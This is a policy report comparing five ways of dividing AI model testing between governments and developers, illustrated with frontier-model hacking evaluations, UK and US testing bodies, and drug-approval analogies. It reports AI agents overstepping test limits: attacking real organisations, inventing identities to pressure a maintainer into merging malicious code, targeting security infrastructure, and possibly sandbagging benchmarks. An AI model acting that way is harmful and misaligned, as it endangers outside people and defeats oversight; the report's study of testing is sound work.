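# Who should test AI models: five levels of regulator involvement, from government testing to self-certification

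## What testing an AI model involves, and five ways to divide the work

An AI evaluation, or test, is a procedure that gives an AI model tasks or attacks to measure what it can do or how it behaves. Developers, the companies that train AI models and decide on their release, test their own products, and government institutes and private laboratories also run tests. Most of the dispute over who should run these tests concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Laws define frontier models by computing power, spending or revenue. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them by performance and includes any system no more than a year behind the best.

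Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that many of a frontier model's abilities emerge without anyone deliberately building them in. It can take special prompts and tools to bring these abilities out. So when a law or a public promise requires a model to be safe, nobody can confirm that it is by reading its design. Someone has to test the model, and someone has to decide whether the test was good enough. The possible arrangements range from the government doing both to the developer certifying its own model without showing anyone the evidence.

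### A hacking test, job by job

Before releasing a new model, a developer may want to know whether it can break into computer systems. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced this question with GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026, and enough testers have published results on Astra and related models to show what this testing involves.

Somebody first has to design the test. The simplest kind is a set of narrow tasks with checkable answers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models but is not a regulator, uses 95 such tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover skills like cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates). A cyber range is a more ambitious test. UK AISI describes its ranges as simulated networks, built by experts,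 in which the model starts with a foothold and has to carry out a whole chain of attack steps by itself. Irregular, a private testing company, tests models on real products instead. The hardest suite in its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* consists of current software and hardware with no planted flaw, so the model may have to find a "zero-day", a vulnerability that nobody knew about.

A test's design can be flawed in ways that only specialists would notice. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which the model turns known flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) raises the possibility of contamination, meaning that the answers were already in the model's training data. OpenAI therefore built a new set of tasks from 20 serious and newly public flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser.

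Next, somebody runs the test, which means connecting the model to tools, allowing it enough time and computing power, and checking that the set-up works, because it sometimes doesn't. On Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest range, OpenAI's later model GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a set-up error had given the model a head start. Companies make mistakes too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, includes a later correction to its health scores, which OpenAI traced to a misconfiguration.

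A test run produces a raw record of the commands the model tried, any reasoning it wrote down, and the tasks it solved and failed. Reviewing this record is a separate job, because a percentage can leave out a good deal. In one of OpenAI's tests, a simulated hacking exercise with decoy targets, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went after the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of trials when it ran without its production safeguards. A table of solved tasks would not have shown that. Anyone who receives only the summary has to rely on the tester's account of what happened.

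Someone then judges the results against a standard. Many developers keep a safety framework, a written policy on which dangers they test for and what they do when a test finds one. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human guidance, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's experts tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine, and the experts concluded that it had reached the Critical level.

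Irregular tested the same model and reached a more guarded conclusion. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 real-product challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra solved none in the top tier of difficulty. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems but that the capabilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two findings don't flatly contradict each other, since the targets differed and Irregular was not applying OpenAI's threshold. But that threshold depends on performance against hardened targets, so someone judging from Irregular's report alone might well have placed the model lower.

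The last step is deciding whether to release the model, which depends on more than the score. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI itself then decided, under its own framework, that the safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model. It released Astra on September 3, 2026, at first limiting the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of users.

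All of these jobs depend on model access, meaning what a tester is allowed to use. The most limited access allows only ordinary queries, such as any customer could send. Deeper access can include versions without safeguards, internal records, or the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses the usual terms: "black-box" testers see only inputs and outputs, "white-box" testers can study the internal workings, and "gray-box" testers have access somewhere in between.

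For a hacking test, the version of a model without safeguards often matters most, because a model that refuses to attack a network looks, from outside, much like one that can't. Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department unit that evaluates AI models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise switched off the cyber safeguards for Zero Energy. As its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) acknowledges, this method shows what the model can do, but not what a member of the public could get it to do.

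### From tests to audits

An audit checks whether a developer's claims, practices and test results are true and adequate, and it may include new tests. In the running example, a tester measures how well Astra hacks. An auditor checks whether OpenAI reported that measurement correctly, whether the test was hard enough to be informative, and whether the promised safeguards exist. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a combination of verification, which confirms a particular claim, such as the amount of computing power used in training, and evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation behind it. Auditors do both systematically and from evidence, so that outsiders can rely on the conclusion. The audits they favour would examine training processes and governance records as well as the model, and would include interviews with staff.

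Stein and colleagues use "audit" more loosely, to include evaluations, and split any audit into three steps: developing the audit, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. They illustrate the steps with a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks. The auditor first chooses or builds benchmarks that fit the purpose, which may require experts in the model, the method and the danger being tested for. The auditor then runs the model on the benchmarks. Formatting the data and getting the software to work together can take a lot of engineering. Finally, the auditor judges the performance data, decides whether more tests or corrective measures are needed, and writes the report.

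These steps correspond to designing, running and judging the hacking test. Stein and colleagues use them to work out which audits are risky enough to need a public body, and for brevity they leave out what happens afterwards, such as publication and enforcement. A comparison of whole arrangements has to include those later stages, because two systems in which the developer designs, runs and judges the test may differ only in whether anybody else learns the results.

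### The five options

Under *government testing*, a public body designs the tests, runs them and judges the results. Under *supervised developer testing*, the developer runs the tests, while the regulator sets or approves them and inspects the results. Under *licensed outside verification*, state-approved private bodies, known in US bills as independent verification organizations (IVOs), test or audit the developer. Under *developer testing with disclosure*, the developer chooses and runs its own tests and must report or publish the results. Under *self-certification*, the developer declares its own model safe or compliant and keeps the evidence inside the company.

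Here is the hacking test under each of them:

| Option | Who designs the test | Who runs it | Who sees the raw results | Who judges them | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | A public body builds the simulated network | The public body, on a copy of the model from the developer | The public body, which may share them with the developer | The public body | The developer, unless a law lets the government block release |
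| Supervised developer testing | The regulator specifies the network and the attack goals, or approves the developer's version | The developer | The developer, and the regulator when it inspects | The regulator | The developer, unless a law lets the regulator block release |
| Licensed outside verification | A private verifier, under rules that the state approves | The verifier, or the developer with the verifier checking its work | The verifier and the developer | The verifier | The developer, unless a law makes the verifier's approval a condition |
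| Developer testing with disclosure | The developer | The developer | The developer; the regulator or the public gets a report | The developer, though readers of the report can dispute its conclusion | The developer |
| Self-certification | The developer | The developer | The developer alone | The developer, which declares the model safe | The developer |

The rows are pure types, and the testing of a real model rarely fits only one. OpenAI tested Astra itself and published a long account, which looks like developer testing with disclosure. Irregular also tested Astra, but it worked with OpenAI and not under a government licence, so this was outside testing but not licensed verification. UK AISI, a public body with its own range, published its Zero Energy results on December 1, 2026, almost three months after Astra's release.

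### Other ways of cutting the range

There is no standard list of options, and writers divide the range differently depending on what they want to know. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, named four forms that auditing might take and expected that there were more. In one, an independent body audits with government-backed power to police and punish. This form doesn't match any single row of the table because it is defined by the power to punish, and such a body could either run the hacking test itself or inspect a developer's run. The second, auditing done entirely inside government by several agencies, is government testing. The third, auditing by one or more private expert organisations, comes close to licensed outside verification but needs no licence. They raised the idea of licensing auditors but doubted that it was feasible for a field with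 so many methods and applications. The fourth, internal auditing followed by publication of at least some of the results, is developer testing with disclosure.

Self-certification is not on that list, which is understandable. The 2020 paper is about claims that outsiders can check, and a developer that keeps its evidence private gives them nothing to check. The list also has no separate entry for supervised developer testing.

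Thurnherr and colleagues divide only the first job, design. Public bodies can develop evaluations alone or jointly with experts under contract. Public bodies or AI companies can also fund third parties to develop them independently. Companies can also develop evaluations themselves, voluntarily or because a law requires it. Tests that a public body develops, alone or with contractors, could serve government testing or supervised developer testing equally well. A test that a grant-funded laboratory builds could be used at any of the five levels. Companies normally develop the tests in developer testing with disclosure and in self-certification. They also do so in supervised developer testing when the regulator merely approves what the developer proposes.

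It can help to treat design separately, as their answer for the running example shows. For black-box hacking tests, they suggest that public bodies fund several third parties to design them, and perhaps also require developers to build some tests whose quality others can verify. Much of the expertise is outside government, and most of the information isn't classified. They would keep design inside government for a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, because that test may draw on classified material and needs deep access to the model.

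They also warn that developing, conducting and interpreting an evaluation can be hard to separate. Some methods have to be developed by trial and error on the particular model, so the designer needs as much access as the person who runs the test. The person interpreting a result may also misread it without knowing how the test was set up. One of Astra's successes in Irregular's suite was an attack through a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox for that test. In an ordinary configuration, an attacker would have needed a further exploit to escape the sandbox. Someone who saw only the word "solved" would have thought the result more worrying than it was. Dividing the jobs among different organisations therefore has a drawback, because they have to pass this kind of knowledge on with the results.

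### Testing, blocking and disclosing

A body can test a model without having the power to stop its release. CAISI, for example, had completed more than 40 evaluations under agreements with developers by May 2026, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, describes the aims as sharing information, "driving voluntary product improvements" and keeping the government informed about what AI can do. Tom's Hardware reported that developers take part voluntarily. Nothing in NIST's description of the agreements would let CAISI hold back a model, even if its staff saw the model take over a simulated network.

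*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. Almost all the evaluation bodies it identifies were also created without power to act on their findings. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Conversely, a regulator with a legal veto could block a release based on a test that someone else ran. "Government testing" therefore describes who runs the tests, and a country could adopt it with or without a veto.

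Disclosure also comes in two kinds, because a developer may have to report its findings to the regulator or to the public. The difference matters for hacking tests. Astra found several zero-days during Irregular's tests, and Irregular published only general descriptions because some of those flaws may still be present in systems that people use. Readers can't check the claim from those descriptions, but a regulator bound to confidentiality could receive the full details. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies could require both a published report, without anything that endangers trade secrets or public safety, and a fuller report for themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose much the same for audits, with the complete report going to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Publication lets independent researchers and competitors look for mistakes.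 A confidential report can contain far more, but it does little good unless the regulator has people who can read it critically.

This report compares the five options on cost, expertise and trust. Cost covers the money and time an arrangement takes, and whether the developer, the industry or the taxpayer pays. Expertise is whether the people doing each job have the skill and model access to do it well. Trust is whether someone with no stake in the model's success would have good reason to believe the result.

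## The government designs and runs the tests

Supporters of government testing tend to start with the fact that a public body that tests an AI model earns nothing when the model goes on sale and loses nothing when the launch is delayed. Under any other arrangement, a company does at least part of the work, and it usually has a financial interest in the result. The developer wants to sell its model, and a private verifier wants the developer to hire it again.

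The government also has knowledge and resources that companies lack. In a blueprint for federal law published on June 2, 2026, OpenAI itself credited the US government with "unique capabilities that no private company can replicate", such as classified intelligence, secure computing environments and expertise in defending against cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop its methods together with industry. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on the blueprint, goes further and argues that if only the government has these assets, it should carry out the evaluations. Weapons are the clearest example, since a tester has to know which details of building one are hard to come by, and some of those details are secret. But Khan warns that the agencies lack workable clearances and data-sharing arrangements for getting such intelligence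 to the people who test models.

A legislature can also compel access, whereas a private tester can only decline the work if a developer refuses access. The European Commission already has the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models. The US and UK bodies described below do not, so this advantage would apply to them only if their legislatures passed a law granting that power.

Deciding how much hacking ability is too much is partly a decision about how much risk the public should carry. OpenAI's blueprint reserves such decisions for democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone". Voters can remove a government that decides badly, but only if they can find out what it decided.

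Khan also argues that, because there are only about five frontier developers, a government team could be quicker to set up than a new private market, which would need standards, a certification scheme and probably grants before it could do much. In Khan's view, the team could also be easier to keep independent, since its assessors would not depend on fees from the companies they assess. The usual American model for outside assessment is FedRAMP, which vets cloud-computing services for federal use. It relies on private assessors because there are too many products for government staff to check.

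The number of developers does understate the work. CAISI's 40-odd evaluations far outnumber the developers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 alone came in three tiers. Khan accepts that new versions and models used only inside companies could increase the volume, and thinks a mix of government and private assessors would then be reasonable. Khan also says a public tester could lose its independence without taking any money. If developers supply the methods and measurements, the tester lends the government's authority to the industry's own standards. Khan proposes letting industry contribute but publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them, and leaving the final wording to the public body.

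### How UK AISI tests a model

Developers give UK AISI access to their models by agreement, often before release, because it has no power to demand access. The first step is to settle what that access includes. The institute seeks two versions of the model: the one customers will use, and a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to follow instructions but never trained to refuse harmful ones. It also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, because further training on a small set of examples can bring out abilities that prompting misses.

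Before and during the tests, the institute's staff talk to the engineers who know the model best. They learn which techniques get the best performance from it and compare their findings with the developer's. The institute seeks guarantees that the developer won't log its queries, because a developer that saw the test questions could train its next model on them. The developer needs to know enough about the test method to believe the result.

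Testers may have little time between the completion of a model and its launch. UK AISI has considered doing most of its work on a "proxy", an earlier model that resembles the final one. It described how close the resemblance must be as an open scientific problem.

Some tests, such as the simulated networks on which Astra and its successor succeeded, measure what a model can do. Others also examine what it is inclined to do. In one set, UK AISI had models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models, one of which had not yet been released. Staff could read the full chain of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers) for the Anthropic models but not for GPT-5, so they had less evidence about GPT-5. A law could require equal access, but under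 a voluntary arrangement the institute has to negotiate for it.

The institute aims to report its findings to the developer before release, when there is still time to strengthen a safeguard. The public receives only a selection of the findings, often later. UK AISI publishes technical papers, accounts of particular tests and a report on trends across frontier models. Its Zero Energy results, for example, came too late for anyone deciding in September whether to use Astra. The developer can release the model whatever the institute finds.

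### CAISI's agreements

CAISI works in much the same way but has closer ties to the security agencies. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, NIST announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

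The agreements provide for tests before a model's public release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research. CAISI can test models in a classified environment and bring in evaluators from other parts of government. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, regularly gives feedback on national security questions. On paper, these arrangements follow the secret-knowledge argument. It is hard to tell how far they do so in practice, because NIST gave the total number of evaluations without breaking it down by developer, danger or result.

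CAISI's work also covers foreign models and topics other than security. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) directed it to study frontier models from China for censorship and for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". These tests may well interest voters, but they have little to do with whether a model can hack a power station. A government tester's priorities depend on the government in office, so they change with elections.

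CAISI also appears to have checked a safeguard as a condition of release. After a June 2026 export-control order took Anthropic's newest models off the market, the company built a new safety filter. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reported that the Commerce Department's AI lab tested the filter before the model Fable 5 returned.

Voluntary agreements cover only the companies that sign them. Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reported that in late June 2026 the White House was still pressing Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others did. Even when companies sign, the public may learn little about the testing. The earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June, the administration reportedly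 told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 created a separate route for government testing, with intelligence and security agencies in charge. The Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days to set it up. The Department of War was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and code-breaking, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. NIST, CAISI's parent, had only a consulting role, and the section doesn't mention CAISI.

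Paragraph (a) calls for a classified benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The agencies must also set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not specify the threshold. It assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Read literally, the phrase refers to the choice of threshold. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to include deciding whether each model is above the threshold. That is probably how the system has to work, since somebody must apply the threshold.

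Paragraph (b) calls for a voluntary framework. While a model is still in development, its developer can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government also jointly choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

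In the text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though some press accounts say they come before public release. The public would therefore wait longer than 30 days if the government used all 30 and the partners then needed time of their own.

Under paragraph (c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. On paper, the government can therefore test a model but not block its release. The testing also covers only one danger, hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but gave excellent advice on making a pathogen would not be a covered frontier model.

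The law firm Linklaters, in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, warned clients that developers might not learn the precise threshold until the government had made a determination. It considered the ban on mandatory preclearance legally effective, but noted that a president can very easily revise or repeal an executive order.

Whether the system was ever voluntary is disputed. Three weeks after the signing, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. OpenAI complied and first released the model to about 20 organisations, whose names are not public. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026)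 cited this episode and the action against Anthropic as proof that the order had set up an involuntary licensing regime.

That slightly overstates what the order did. Paragraph (c) stops Section 3 from being the legal basis for a licence, but it doesn't limit the government's other powers, and the administration used export controls against Anthropic. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor has good reason to agree to a "voluntary" request. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) similarly argues that the labs probably judged that resisting would be worse for them than complying. The government can thus get some of the effect of a veto without stating its grounds or meeting a legal test.

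### The unpublished framework

The administration met its deadline of August 1, 2026. Two days later, the White House announced that the framework was complete, and an official told CBS News the same (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House also withheld the framework document, which is not classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

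On August 4, staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to go through the White House's framework for evaluating AI models. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. The word "baffling" came from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology.

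The most specific leak concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, who said the vetting would apply to the top products of US developers and exempt open models. The exemption is understandable for now because open models are less capable than the best closed ones, but it would look worse if they caught up. A company can withdraw a closed model after discovering a problem, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so testing before release matters more for an open model than for an equally capable closed one.

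In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy favours the biggest companies because only they know the rules. Stan also reports that the previews mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. This seems to conflict with Forlini's account of smaller companies at the August meeting, though a few may have attended while most did not. If the leak is accurate, open-weight developers missed a briefing on rules that don't apply to them, but they have no official text to check this against.

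The White House had not published the framework when CBS News (2026) reported on it on September 10, or when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reviewed what remained unknown on October 13. As of early December, there is no sign that it has been released. Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. UK AISI depends on American companies for the models it most needs to test, so the answer could determine how much work it can do.

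Some of this secrecy is justified, because anyone who knows the questions in a hacking benchmark can train a model to pass it, or to fail it on purpose and stay under the threshold. De Mooy accepts that part of the material should remain classified but argues that the threshold can be public. For decades, US export-control rules have listed thresholds for encryption key length and computer hardware performance, so companies could work out their obligations while the government kept its assessment methods secret.

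The comparison is imperfect because anyone can count the bits in an encryption key, while a score for hacking ability means little without the test that produced it. De Mooy suggests addressing this with a public screen, based on computing power or broad categories of capability, that tells developers whether to expect a review. The government would then use the secret benchmark to measure what the model can do.

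De Mooy also wants a deadline for the review. If the government hasn't decided by then, the developer may release the model, and officials who want to hold it back must cite a legal power and give reasons. OpenAI's blueprint has a similar rule. It proposes a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan objects that such a rule constrains developers least when the agency is busiest, and would prefer a time-limited extension.

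De Mooy worries that officials will hold up a model indefinitely without explaining why, as a company might well worry after the summer of 2026. Khan worries about the rare model that could cause a catastrophe, which neither a published warning nor a later lawsuit would undo. Allowing officials a single short extension, only with written reasons, would partly address both concerns. Anthropic went further in June and proposed a regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

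### The July 2026 accident at UK AISI

Testing can also do damage. On July 28, 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. An AI agent in a routine hacking test had gone beyond the simulated network and was acting against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour and later published its findings in an *Incident Report* (2026).

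The test compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project and invented several identities to pressure the person responsible for approving changes, who refused. The investigation found no resulting harm, but AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on somebody being alert.

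By these figures, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That is not a general rate of misbehaviour, because one long episode produced most of the actions, and some agents found and reused material that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs were not independent.

The test's set-up contributed a lot to the agents' behaviour. The institute had given them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt wrongly implied that the task had no solution within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary with earlier models. Nobody was watching with a monitor designed for the test either, and general network security raised the alarm three days after the behaviour began. The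 faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

The institute could not establish whether the agents mistook the real targets for part of an exercise, and called its evidence mixed. It also could not tell how likely such behaviour would be under other conditions.

UK AISI has since promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that UK AISI had by then scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

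Developers face these dangers too. By early August, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their own models had broken into other companies' systems. But the danger is more concentrated for a public tester, which can take the most capable models from several developers and remove their safeguards. That access makes the tester useful, but it also means that an error in its set-up can do more harm than an error by an ordinary customer. The Congressional Research Service sees a related risk in the American plan, which would gather sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems and so give hostile hackers an attractive target.

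UK AISI discovered and investigated this accident, then wrote the account of it. It was open about its mistakes and planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit evaluator. Still, an institute that tests other organisations' models needs someone else to examine its own procedures, preferably before an accident happens.

### Separate assessors

The American order raises a similar problem about judgement. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly designed, or the agency misreads a result, no outside expert is in a position to notice. The agency could then miss a dangerous model or subject a harmless one to weeks of review.

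The Federation's proposal, published in October 2026, would put an assessor between the developers and the deciding agencies. The Defense Department would choose the assessors from the federally funded research and development centres, which universities or non-profit bodies run. The Federation names several candidates with experience in AI and cybersecurity, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and a national security centre run by MITRE.

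These centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the department, so the government wouldn't have to build a new institution. Their sponsorship agreements restrict outside work, which means they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. An extra stage would add some delay, which the Federation considers manageable. The Federation has also proposed a new centre of this type for the Commerce Department in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, partly because such a centre can compete with industry for staff more easily than a government office can.

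The proposal deals better with honest error than with political pressure. A second team of cleared experts could rerun the benchmark, spot a faulty task and tell the NSA that its threshold made no sense. But the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would select the assessors and already pays them. A centre that gets most of its income from the department might hesitate to contradict one of the department's most powerful agencies. The government would also keep the final decision, and the assessor's reports would presumably be secret. The centres would be more independent of the NSA if their funding came through the Commerce Department, or if they also reported to congressional committees.

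The Federation's other recommendation, which would be easier to carry out, is that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for who can become a trusted partner. Under the order, these partners get the most capable models before anyone else outside government, but a hospital network or a small security company currently has no way to find out how to qualify.

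## The regulator sets the tests and the developer runs them

In supervised developer testing, the company runs tests that the regulator controls. Makers of medicines, cars and airliners already test their products in roughly this way before selling them.

Having the developer run the tests has practical advantages. Its engineers know how to get the best performance out of their model, which UK AISI's staff have to learn from them in conversation. The developer also has the computers, and the version of the model without safeguards never has to leave its premises. A regulator that only inspects results can also cover far more products. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had accepted filings for 1,245 generative AI services by October 31, 2026, according to its notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). No state laboratory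 could study that many services as closely as UK AISI studies a frontier model.

The regulator still controls the standard. OpenAI and Irregular reached different conclusions about GPT-6 Astra partly because they attacked different targets. A regulator could have specified the browser, the operating system and the number of attempts, so everyone knew what a pass meant. It could also have stopped the developer from choosing an easy test.

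A country could introduce such a system in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "release gate" that starts with companies sharing their safety results. Independent bodies would later add their own tests, and regulators might eventually decide whether to authorise release. If the results were unconvincing, regulators could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

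### Drug approval

A company that wants to try a new drug on people in the United States first sends its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object. The company then runs the trials in phases. Phase I tests for basic toxicity in healthy people, and Phases II and III test for safety and effectiveness in patients. The FDA sees the results on roughly the same schedule as the company, though in less detail. After the trials, the company submits a huge file of data, and the FDA decides whether to approve the drug for sale.

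Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this "approval regulation": the regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the data to decide what the company may do next. The two powers strengthen each other. A drug regulator, for example, can insist on proper trials because the company can't sell the drug without them, and the regulator needs the trial data to make a sensible decision. The regulator usually wants more proof than the company does, so the company tests more than it otherwise would.

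Drug companies also have good reason to keep the regulator's trust, because the newest drugs earn the most and even a profitable company depends on future approvals. The same should be true of AI developers, which release new models several times a year.

Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless doubt that the system would transfer easily. A molecule stays the same, so the FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients who took it. An AI model changes when somebody trains it further or connects it to new tools, and it's unclear how much change makes it a new product that needs its own approval. A failed drug also does little harm on a shelf, whereas someone could steal and use an unapproved model. This raises the question of whether a regulator should approve a model's training as well as its release.

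Carpenter and Ezell see measurement and enforcement as the biggest obstacles. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong. They have established ways to measure liver damage, for example, and large trials produce enough cases to estimate its probability. Tests of AI models mostly cover dangers that someone has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare these tests to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

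When enforcing its rules, the FDA can tell that a trial is taking place because hospitals, funders and outside scientists take part. An AI developer can do much of its testing in private. Banks also do much of their work in private, but American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

The measurement objection has weakened somewhat for hacking. Testers can now run a model through the same simulated network a dozen times and count how often it breaks in. The count still doesn't give the probability that someone will use the model to shut down a hospital, which is closer to what a drug regulator would want to know. Carpenter and Ezell don't consider the obstacles permanent. The American drug law of 1906 gave the government no veto over new medicines. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove effectiveness came in 1962.

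The FDA's record after approval is less encouraging. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, for which companies had promised 85 further studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of those promises. A company has less to gain from finishing the work once its product is on sale, so an AI regulator should be wary of approving a model in exchange for a developer's promise to test it later.

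### China's question banks

China applies supervised developer testing to AI on a large scale. Under rules from 2023, any provider of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a safety assessment and make a filing. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The technical document TC260-003 set out the tests in February 2024. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

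The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and nine concern discrimination. The rest range from breaches of copyright and privacy to unreliable answers in fields like medicine. The list does not include the ability to hack a network or design a weapon. TC260-003 had a passage telling developers to watch for such dangers, but the May 2024 draft of the national standard dropped it, as the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise points out in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. China's system therefore shows how a regulator can supervise developers' tests, but it provides little guidance on how to test for catastrophic dangers.

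The provider must build three banks of questions. The largest checks whether the model's answers are acceptable, and the other two check whether it refuses the right questions. The last column of this table is calculated from the minimum sample sizes and pass marks.

| What the provider tests | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, with people checking | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
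| Acceptable answers, with software checking | The same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused | 15 |

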